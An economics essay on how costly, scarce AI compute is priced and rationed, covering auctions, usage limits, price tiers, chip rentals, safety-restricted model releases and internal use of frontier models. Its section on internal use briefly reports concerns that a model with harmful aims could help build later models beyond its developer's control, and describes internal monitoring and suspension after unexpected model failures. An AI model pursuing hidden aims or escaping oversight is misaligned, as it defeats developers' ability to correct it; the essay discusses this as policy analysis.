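Employers might pay ten times a skilled worker's wage to use an AI because they can't find a worker or can't wait for one, want fewer people to know a secret, or get better work from the AI.

A drug company that expects a patented drug to earn $1 billion a year gains about $2.7 million for every day the drug reaches the market sooner, enough to run one copy for about 180 hours at $15,000 an hour. But copies could speed up only part of drug development, since clinical trials still have to wait for patients to respond.

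AI research and chip design can justify high prices because one discovery applies at a large scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to serving customers, an idea that cuts the compute for each answer by 1% would save $250 million a year. That would pay for a $15,000-an-hour copy to run non-stop for almost two years. A small improvement to a chip design likewise pays off on every chip sold.

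Trading firms and armies would pay for an advantage over rivals. A fund with $10 billion under management earns an extra $10 million if an AI raises its return by 0.1 percentage points, but the gain may disappear once competitors buy the same system. Military planning has no market price, and in wartime a government might pay almost anything for a better plan.

Anthropic has already spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The same money would hire a $150-an-hour specialist for about four months. Finding a flaw in widely used encryption could easily be worth more than $100,000, because the flaw affects everyone who relies on that encryption.

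Most hours of work in these fields are worth far less. A drug company would assign its first few copies to its most promising compounds, but might have only routine paperwork left for the thousandth. A small number of copies could therefore sell at very high prices even if few buyers would pay those prices for many copies.

### Who would win an auction for scarce copies

Suppose a developer has 1,700 copies that cost $15,000 an hour to run. It auctions them by the hour, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The bids below are invented.

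| Bidder | Copies wanted | Bid per copy per hour | Copies won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms | 400 | $40,000 | 400 |
| Drug companies | 700 | $25,000 | 700 |
| Chip designers | 900 | $18,000 | 600 |
| Hospitals securing their software | 1,000 | $6,000 | 0 |
| Malaria researchers | 500 | $300 | 0 |

The price is $18,000 because the chip designers bid that much for 300 copies they did not get. If the developer's chip capacity doubled, the chip designers would get all 900 copies and the price would fall to $15,000. The hospitals and malaria researchers would still get none, because their bids would not cover the running cost even if chips were plentiful.

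With an auction, the developer does not have to guess how valuable each project is, and high prices encourage investment in more chips. An auction probably works well when the bidders are similar. If one chip designer outbids another, the most likely reason is that it has a better use for the copies.

Willingness to pay works much less well for comparing a trading firm with malaria researchers. A trader who spots a price change a second before everyone else makes money largely at other traders' expense. A malaria treatment could save many lives, but the people it would save have little money, and researchers who publish their results for free earn almost nothing from them. Hospitals may also underbid, because much of the harm from stolen patient records falls on patients, who had no say in the bid.

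Auctions can reinforce existing advantages, because a firm that profits from its copies can bid more for additional copies. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could deepen incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. Developers can also allocate capacity through subscriptions, usage caps and long-term contracts, which may favour different customers.

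### What extra spending bought in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is unusually good evidence of what spending on AI can achieve, because it reports failed attempts as well as successes. The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check the proof. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours.

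A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none on the same budget. These results may understate what the models can do, because part of the budget is spent on translating arguments into Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

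Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The extra money paid for both longer attempts and more of them, and Epoch AI did not design the runs to separate their effects.

With one attempt per problem, raising the spending limit per attempt from $300 to about $550 increased the number of problems Astra solved from two to three. The higher limit resulted from a billing error. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really spent between $545 and $572. The third solution, which disproved a conjecture dating from 1931, cost $405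 and did not count because it was over the $300 limit. The comparison is imperfect because Astra's budget display showed more money left than it really had, which may have changed how it worked.

The later attempts show where trying again helped.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
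| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 needed neither a larger budget nor a second attempt. Problems 548 and 571 seem to have needed both, since each solution cost more than $300 and only one attempt in three succeeded. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, but three attempts are too few to establish the true rate.

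Repeated attempts failed on most of the other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures, all unsuccessful. With even a one-in-ten chance per attempt, about 17 should have succeeded. AI could solve some of these problems by other means. According to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

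A solution costs far more when failed attempts are included. The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, but the whole effort cost more than $44,000 per problem solved. Most companies report only the successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost only for the tokens that found its ten solutions, which Willison reports as less than $2,000 each. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried other problems without success, but has not disclosed how many or what those attempts cost.

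Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that the original run had an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, which many research grants could cover. But a mathematician with $300 to spend on one of the run's 68 problems, chosen at random, would have had only a 3% chance of solving it. A department with $20,000 could have tried all of them and solved two.

Buying many attempts works well here because Lean automatically identifies the successful ones. Ord expects extra inference to help most with problems like these, whose answers can be verified objectively. It would help less with battle plans, for example, because a general who bought 100 of them would still have to work out which was best.

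## How do AI companies ration scarce access?

Developers sell subscriptions and tokens at posted prices and rarely auction access by the hour. When demand at those prices exceeds what their chips can handle, they have to slow, shorten or refuse some requests. Customers encountered most of the available rationing methods during 2026.

### Usage limits, peak hours and smaller models

In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models found that an allowance meant to last five hours ran out in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers their sessions would use up the allowance faster at peak hours. The company also stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had said that a default setting for how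 the model thinks was now lower.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, explained to Scientific American why flat fees work badly for AI. A heavy user of an online office suite costs the provider little more than a light user, but someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much to serve. Usage limits cap that cost and favour light users, who pay the same fee and never reach the limit.

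The peak-hour rule is a form of peak-load pricing. A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them may be mostly idle at night. Under peak-load pricing, daytime customers pay for the extra chips their demand requires, while night-time customers pay little more than the cost of the electricity. Limits can have the same effect as prices. Suppose a $20 plan covers 40 hours of work a month, or 50 cents an hour. If afternoon work counts double, the plan covers only 20 afternoon hours, at $1 each, although the advertised price is still $20. This doesn't affect a programmer who can leave a job running overnight, but it doubles the hourly price for a teacher who needs help during an afternoon lesson.

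Peak-hour rules would probably help less with an expensive human-level system. A drug company that pays thousands of dollars an hour for a copy has good reason to run it day and night, which leaves few quiet hours to move work into.

Developers can also save compute by giving customers a smaller model unless they ask for a larger one. Heim says that Anthropic began using Claude Sonnet, one of its smaller models, as the default. ChatGPT's Auto mode decides for each question whether a quick answer is enough. These defaults free the best model for hard questions and favour customers who know which model they need and how to select it. People who cannot judge an answer may not notice that it came from a weaker model.

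### Why companies often prefer limits to higher prices

Heim expects companies to raise prices eventually, but he thinks that for now they prefer usage limits "so everybody gets the experience". Limits probably also make commercial sense, because they affect only the heaviest users and companies can relax them when new chips arrive. A higher subscription price would affect every customer, including light users who contribute little to the shortage and might leave for a competitor.

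The drawback of usage limits is that they apply regardless of how valuable the work is. A subscriber repairing a clinic's booking system has to stop at the same cap as one designing party invitations. A higher price would favour the clinic only if it could pay more than the party host.

Equal sharing also works only if each share is large enough to be useful. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI had 170,000 human-level copies and divided their time equally, each user would get about 86 seconds a week. A developer with such a system would probably have to rely much more on high prices, long contracts and choosing its customers.

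### How price tiers sort customers

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for much the same product according to what they are willing to pay. A seller usually doesn't know what each customer would pay, so it offers several versions and lets customers choose.

Suppose 50 students would each pay up to $20 a month for a model and ten firms would each pay up to $200. Leaving running costs aside, a seller that can set only one price earns $1,200 at $20 and $2,000 at $200, so it charges $200 and the students go without. If it adds a slow plan for $20, it can serve the students too. If each firm values the slow plan at $50, it would gain $30 by choosing that plan, so the seller can charge at most $170 for the fast one. Total revenue still rises to $2,700.

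The seller would earn even more if the slow plan were worse. If firms valued it at only $20, the seller could charge them the full $200 for the fast plan. A company can therefore have a reason to restrict its cheap plan even when it has plenty of chips. If serving a student costs more than $20, the company also has no reason to keep the cheap plan, except as an investment in future customers. High running costs would therefore tend to eliminate the plans that spread access most widely.

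OpenAI changed its tiers at its developer conference on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that the company was launching a $500 monthly plan and halving usage on the $200 plan from 30 October. Finance.ua's *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за $500*, a Russian-language summary, gives the allowances as multiples of those on Plus, the $20 plan. The last column of the table below shows the price divided by the allowance.

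| Plan | Monthly price | Allowance (Plus = 1) | Price per Plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Pro 200, until 29 October | $200 | 20 | $10 |
| Pro 200, from 30 October | $200 | 10 | $20 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | 25 | $20 |

In effect, OpenAI ended a 50% bulk discount. A subscriber who used all of the old $200 allowance would have to pay $500 to keep working at the same rate.

The $500 plan also includes priority. It is the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, a mode that generates up to 300 tokens a second in OpenAI's coding tool, as much as eight times the standard speed. Paid priority favours people who lose money while they wait, such as an engineer whose company's website is down.

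Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, linked the changes to a shortage of computing power. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за 500 долларов* offers some support for that. It reported that OpenAI was reopening the $200 plan to new customers, which implies that it had earlier stopped accepting them, as a company without spare chips might. But Finance.ua reported that existing $200 subscribers would each get $2,500 in credits to use by the end of the year. That is more than the price of a year's subscription, and a lot for a company short of chips to give away. The new tiers could equally be an attempt to earn more from heavy users, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives without knowing how busy OpenAI's chips are.

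### Reserving chips

Companies that want to train or run their own models need chips instead of a subscription, and in 2026 chips became harder to rent. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report republished in Hindustan Times. Older chips like the H100 normally get cheaper as better ones arrive.

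Cloud providers have also tightened their contract terms. Earlier in the AI boom, small companies could rent a cluster from a provider such as Amazon Web Services without a multi-year commitment. Providers now require multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes ask start-ups to find a guarantor.

These terms can exclude a customer who could afford the computing it needs. Hindustan Times describes a start-up that needed 120 chips for two months in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, two months would cost about $530,000. A three-year contract would cost about $9.5 million, with $2.8 million due upfront at the 30% rate.

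Providers have a reasonable case for such terms because they must pay for a data centre years before they recover the money. But reservations favour customers with good credit and predictable needs. They also encourage hoarding, which can leave some chips idle while the market seems full. Some companies have signed for more capacity than they need in case they cannot get it later, and others have had to resell chips after their forecasts proved too high.

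Even very large buyers cannot always get the computing power they want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided against it for the time being, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Anthropic instead turned to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which agreed in May to lease it computing power. Chip owners also need chips for their own work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that competing at the frontier takes priority in how Google uses its chips, according to 9to5Google (2026).

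### The price cuts of late November

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that the chip rental market was showing signs of cooling. Parekh (2026) summarised the figures in the technology newsletter *AI*. SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 to $10–12 per chip-hour. It was also advertising about 50,000 older H200 chips, which Anthropic had been renting, at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

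Parekh wrote that Anthropic had handed the H200s back, but other accounts of the same SemiAnalysis note are more cautious. *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, from the Vietnamese business site CafeF, says that Anthropic might not renew the lease after mid-2027 and that neither company had confirmed this. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and even wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Musk has an interest in saying so, since his company rents computing power to Anthropic. But Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were also due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, so giving up one cluster of older chips would not show that it needed less computing overall.

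The price cut also has a modest explanation. CafeF reports that the analyst firm New Street Research told clients SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. On those figures, small customers had been paying 25% to 50% more per chip than those two companies. The shortage had cost small customers more than it cost the largest developers, and they gained most when it eased.

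Market rents had also fallen, though they were still high. An index of actual rental deals showed rental prices for two Blackwell chips falling, with the B300 down 24% since mid-October and the B200 down about 9% since early November. Parekh still puts B200 rents 48% higher than in late August.

A few weeks of lower prices are weak evidence that the shortage was ending, but supply is clearly growing in response. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. If demand stays at current levels, shortages might therefore last a year or two. Part of any relief in the United States may come from reduced access elsewhere, since new American rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia and could redirect those chips to American data centres.

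A human-level system would quickly increase demand for rented chips, because it would make previously unprofitable work worth renting more chips for. Either side can end SpaceX's leases on 90 days' notice, so tenants can return chips they do not need, but a landlord that developed a valuable system of its own could also take its chips back.

### Refusals for safety

A developer may also refuse permission because it fears misuse. Three releases in 2026 were restricted for this reason, at least initially or in part, but each also had other barriers to access.

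In April, Anthropic gave **Claude Mythos Preview** to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that over 40 more organisations had access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more. An invitation list like this favours large, established organisations over independent researchers.

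In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to release the Preview generally and first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Willison found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable. The model also cost $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times GPT-6 Astra's rate, although Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits.

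Safety may have been a sufficient reason for Anthropic to restrict the Preview, but outsiders could not tell whether the company also lacked enough chips for a general release. It had tightened its usage limits only days earlier, and Claude Code's popularity was contributing to frequent outages.

The evidence is much clearer for a later version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable generally, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, but offers Mythos only to vetted security and life-science organisations. Since both run on the same weights, a shortage of chips cannot easily explain the difference in access. The restriction may matter little for ordinary work. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards.

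Governments, as well as developers, can restrict access. Mythos 5, an earlier version, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved the move and lifted export controls.

**GPT-6 Astra.** By the end of September, OpenAI was releasing Astra's newest uses in stages that followed its price tiers. Shivam's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* reported that Dots, assistants that run continuously on Astra, went first to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers. The fastest version required the $500 plan. Running assistants continuously uses a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips could explain why OpenAI started with its highest-paying customers, but ordinary marketing could explain it too.

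Permission matters for GPT-6.2 Astra too, because OpenAI has said that the model's safeguards might constrain some security research. When the model declines a request, the customer can tell that money is not the obstacle, but customers waiting for a new feature usually cannot tell whether OpenAI is short of chips, still testing the feature or encouraging people to upgrade.

**Gemini 4 Carbon.** Google announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and initially gave it only to a selected group of cyber defenders. Members of Fairwind, a programme with over 650 partners, were to get access next (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google said it would use the early feedback to refine the model's safeguards (Help Net Security, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*).

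Fairwind's rules fit that explanation. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on applicants, gives access only to their internal security teams, and forbids them to share or resell it. A company whose only problem was a shortage of chips would have little reason to impose such rules. However, applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs non-customers to a page on getting started, so the programme may also help sell its cloud services.

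The restriction lasted only 13 days. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Access in Google's consumer app requires a $100-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, so the main barrier for most people became the price rather than the need for permission. Google also offered 10,000 scientists free use for six months.

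Carbon's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, suggests that chips were not the main constraint. A company short of chips would be unlikely to seek more customers by offering a discount and free access. The 13 days may still have given Google time to prepare more capacity. Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* reports that the price was due to double on 1 December. The increase could be the planned end of a promotion, an attempt to limit demand, or both.

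## When would a developer keep its best model for internal use?

A developer whose chips are all in use can serve another customer only by giving up some of its own research, so it should sell access only when customers will pay more than that research is worth.

Suppose one copy of a human-level system costs $1,000 an hour to run. An outside buyer offers $1,500 an hour, while an internal research project would gain $2,000 from the same hour. After that cost, selling makes $500 and the project makes $1,000, so the company keeps the copy. The running cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

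With spare chips, the company would run two copies, one for the customer and one for the project. But if the running cost were $1,700, the company would lose $200 an hour on the sale while still gaining $300 on the project. It would then use the model only internally, even with chips idle and without anyone having decided to keep the model secret. It would sell to this customer only once the running cost fell below $1,500.

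Extra copies are usually worth less to researchers than the first few. Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies of its best model, the first is worth $2,000 an hour internally, and each further copy is worth $1 less than the one before. If customers will pay $1,500 an hour per copy, the developer keeps about 500 copies and sells access to the rest. If they will pay $1,800, it keeps about 200.

A chip shortage can explain why a company sells little access to its best model, but it can explain selling none only if even the last copy the company can run is worth more to its researchers than to any customer. A company that holds back every copy probably has another reason, such as fear of misuse or a wish to hide its progress from rivals.

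Internal research can cut the cost of every answer the developer sells and help produce the next model sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating AI development to its models speeds up the company's work. These benefits are hard to measure, so executives who believe in them strongly could justify almost any allocation to internal use.

### What could tip the choice towards release

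The $2,000 is a forecast of what the research will eventually be worth, whereas the customer pays now. The table below shows several variations on the original example, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Value of selling an hour | Value of internal use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,500 | $2,000 | Keep |
| Research pays off in two years and investors want 30% a year | $1,500 | $1,180 | Sell |
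| A rival sells a similar model for $1,100 | $1,100 | $2,000 | Keep |
| The same rival, but each hour sold also secures $1,000 of later profit | $2,100 | $2,000 | Sell |
| No rival, but use brings data worth $200 and reputation worth $350 | $2,050 | $2,000 | Sell |

If investors want a 30% annual return, $2,000 in two years is worth 2,000 ÷ 1.3², or about $1,180, today. A developer that regularly has to raise money may also need sales to persuade investors that its models are useful. A developer with a profitable parent company, such as Google DeepMind, can probably wait longer.

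Competition can make a developer more or less likely to keep its best model for internal use. A rival's product lowers the price that customers will pay, which makes internal use more attractive. But a developer that delays release may permanently lose customers who build their software around the rival's model.

Releasing a model also lets a developer learn from how people use it, and a well-regarded product helps the developer recruit staff and sell its cheaper models. A company that expected its system to put it years ahead of everyone else would not release the system for these benefits. If it valued the internal project at $20,000 an hour, it would keep the copy for internal use in every row of the table.

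### How companies divide their chips

Companies do not disclose what they think an hour of research is worth, but how they divide their chips gives a clue. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the share was much larger in 2024. The 2025 amounts below are shares of a total bill of $16.3 billion, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

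| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $5 billion (74%) | about $8 billion (50%) |
| Inference | $1.8 billion (26%) | about $8 billion (50%) |

About two-thirds of the extra spending went to inference, which is consistent with the company giving customers more chips as their demand grows. But it also spent over $3 billion more on research than the year before.

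The 2024 figures come from documents OpenAI shared with investors that September, so they include forecasts for the final quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over several years. The figures for both years leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so they understate the share that served customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference compute. It earned $1.50 for each dollar of inference, the same ratio as the outside offer in the example. If OpenAI followed the decision rule when dividing its chips, it expected its last dollar of research compute to be worth at least as much as it would earn by spending another dollar of compute on customers. Those earnings may be well below $1.50, which is an average and a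 poor guide to what one more hour of chip time would earn. Revenue also has to cover costs other than compute.

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget, which reportedly totaled $6.8 billion, on research and training. Google's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud that year. This split measures something different from OpenAI's even split, because the Cloud half includes chips Google rents to other developers as well as Gemini models it runs for businesses, while the other half includes consumer products such as search. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's total, but calls this partly guesswork.

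Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and training compute in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company could use half its compute this way and still release each model as soon as it was ready, so a large research share does not mean that a company is hiding its best model.

The decision rule also assumes that people within a company agree on what its projects are worth. Google's researchers are fiercely divided over this, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, and the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut contributed to his departure.

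People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. They also said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until recently, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Even at a company with more chips than almost any other, a senior researcher may not get enough compute, and personal influence can decide who gets it.

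### Agents and unreleased models at work inside companies

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from 1% in March, but that Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

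The number of agents is a poor guide to how much compute they use. A developer with a tenth of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 1.4 million streams even with very long inputs, according to the earlier estimate. If each agent needed one stream, 30,000 agents would use about 2% of that capacity. But agents also start experiments, which made up most of the cost in the NanoGPT test, so a few thousand agents that train new models could use far more compute than 30,000 that edit code.

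OpenAI has also used a model internally before it was ready for wider use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI suspended access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It then built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access.

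In this case, using the model internally first gave OpenAI a chance to find problems before customers did, so not every gap between internal use and release is hoarding. But the model was already doing real work when the company discovered that its tests were inadequate.

### What outsiders lose when the best model stays inside

Many company safety policies focus on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A model that its developer uses to write code or run experiments could cause harm before it has any customers.

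Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). One concern is that a company might use a model with harmful aims to develop later models, and lose control of them. Another is that a company might gain great power from its internal systems without governments or the public noticing. Apollo found that there appeared to be no rules for internal use.

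Keeping the best models internal would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how fast AI was improving. Ord points out that policymakers may not know whether progress is accelerating or whether they need emergency measures. The public can't try the models either, so opinion has less chance to adjust before a release, and the shock is more abrupt. Public tests would not solve this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

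An expensive early period could also help outsiders prepare. Ord suggests that human-level systems might be shown to policymakers and used for safety research before they are cheap enough to transform society. The developer would have to tell officials that the system exists and give researchers enough compute to study it.

Companies have begun to offer some oversight voluntarily. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own staff, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It also says it screens every action its agents take on the internal platform. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

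In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and released six at the time, according to Soni. These disclosures give outsiders much more information than they had in 2025, but each company still chooses what to measure and could stop publishing.

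### How far EU and California rules reach

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Ord says that inference used to train a model counts towards this total, but a company that passed the threshold with an internal model would not face these duties until it placed the model on the EU market.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But it does not require them to tell the public what an unreleased model can do or how much compute they use for research.

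Ord suggests that the problem may call for rules that apply to a whole company instead of to each model it releases. He also thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

### A proposal to log compute and shift it to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development without switching off chips. Companies would move compute from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers, and outsiders would check that they had.

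Each company would first log all its computing jobs, recording how many chip-hours each one used, who ran it, when, and on what kind of chip. For a job that runs a model, the log would also record which model and how many tokens. An internal agent's entry would link to any AI research jobs the agent had started, so large experiments launched by 30,000 agents could be traced back to them.

The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are hard to classify. Anthropic used a similarly strict rule for its 6% figure, counting compute as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

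Every two weeks, for example, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, with an error estimate. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, so that readers could judge whether it had labeled them honestly. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen made up figures for how a company might divide its compute, to show what a disclosure might look like. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of the company's compute without a slowdown. During a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The figures are not recommended limits.

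In the example at the start of this section, a limit on capabilities research could rule out the $2,000 project, and the copy would go to the customer who offered $1,500. If customers had previously received about a fifth of the company's compute, a 51% share would give them around two and a half times as much. More copies would be available and prices would probably fall. However, a limit on research compute alone would not oblige the company to release its best model, so the company could use the extra chips to serve an older one.

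A company could also cheat by doing research on undeclared chips or labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because one would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that more thorough audits could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a reported research share of 20% could be as high as 26%, still far below 66%. Nobody has yet tested the 6% estimate against a company determined to evade the limit.

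Penalties for false disclosures would matter as well as audits. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect this would lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully themselves.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar but conditional shift of resources. Its plan would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to serving users, building applications or making further automation safer. Less dangerous research would be unaffected. But a regulator could apply the thresholds only if it knew what the company's internal systems were doing, so it would need records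 much like the logs Dean and Larsen describe.

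## Which firms and countries would gain economically first?

Companies that make or own chips would probably gain first, because the developer of an expensive human-level system has to pay for computing long before the system earns anything. They would earn money whether the developer sold access or kept every copy for research.

| Group | What it owns | What it must buy | Who can charge it more |
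|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Chip designs, factories | Memory, manufacturing equipment | Memory makers |
| Cloud owners | Chips, data centres | New chips, electricity | Chip makers, power companies |
| Frontier developers | Model weights | Chip time | Cloud owners |
| Large firms with valuable problems | Patents, data, customers | Copies of the system | Frontier developers |
| Smaller firms | Local customers, specialist knowledge | Subscriptions, software built on the system | Developers, software suppliers |
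| Households | Labour, savings | Subscriptions, ordinary goods | All of the above |

Some companies belong to several groups. Google designs chips, owns data centres and develops frontier models, so it pays fewer outsiders than OpenAI does.

### From chip makers to households

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, says chip production is limiting new AI capacity this year. But Nvidia has to pay its own suppliers, including memory makers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in one quarter. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components,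 and only three companies supply most of it.

Cloud owners would gain next. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Once an owner has paid off an older chip, nearly all of its rent can be profit. On Matsuoka's assumptions, an H100 costs about 7 cents an hour in electricity and 25 cents in other operating costs. The slightly newer H200 draws the same power, and it rented for around $6.50 an hour in late November.

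Cloud owners also take the largest risk, because they pay for new chips years before they know what customers will want. Matsuoka estimates that the announced data centres will pay for themselves only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years and the best models keep their high prices. He gives a 25% chance of a crash in which the data centres don't pay for themselves, but chip makers would already have sold the chips by then.

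Frontier developers own their models' weights but often have to rent the chips they use. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had almost reached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Its compute bill reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the second quarter. That is between half and four-fifths of revenue at the March and May rates, although the bill also covered research.

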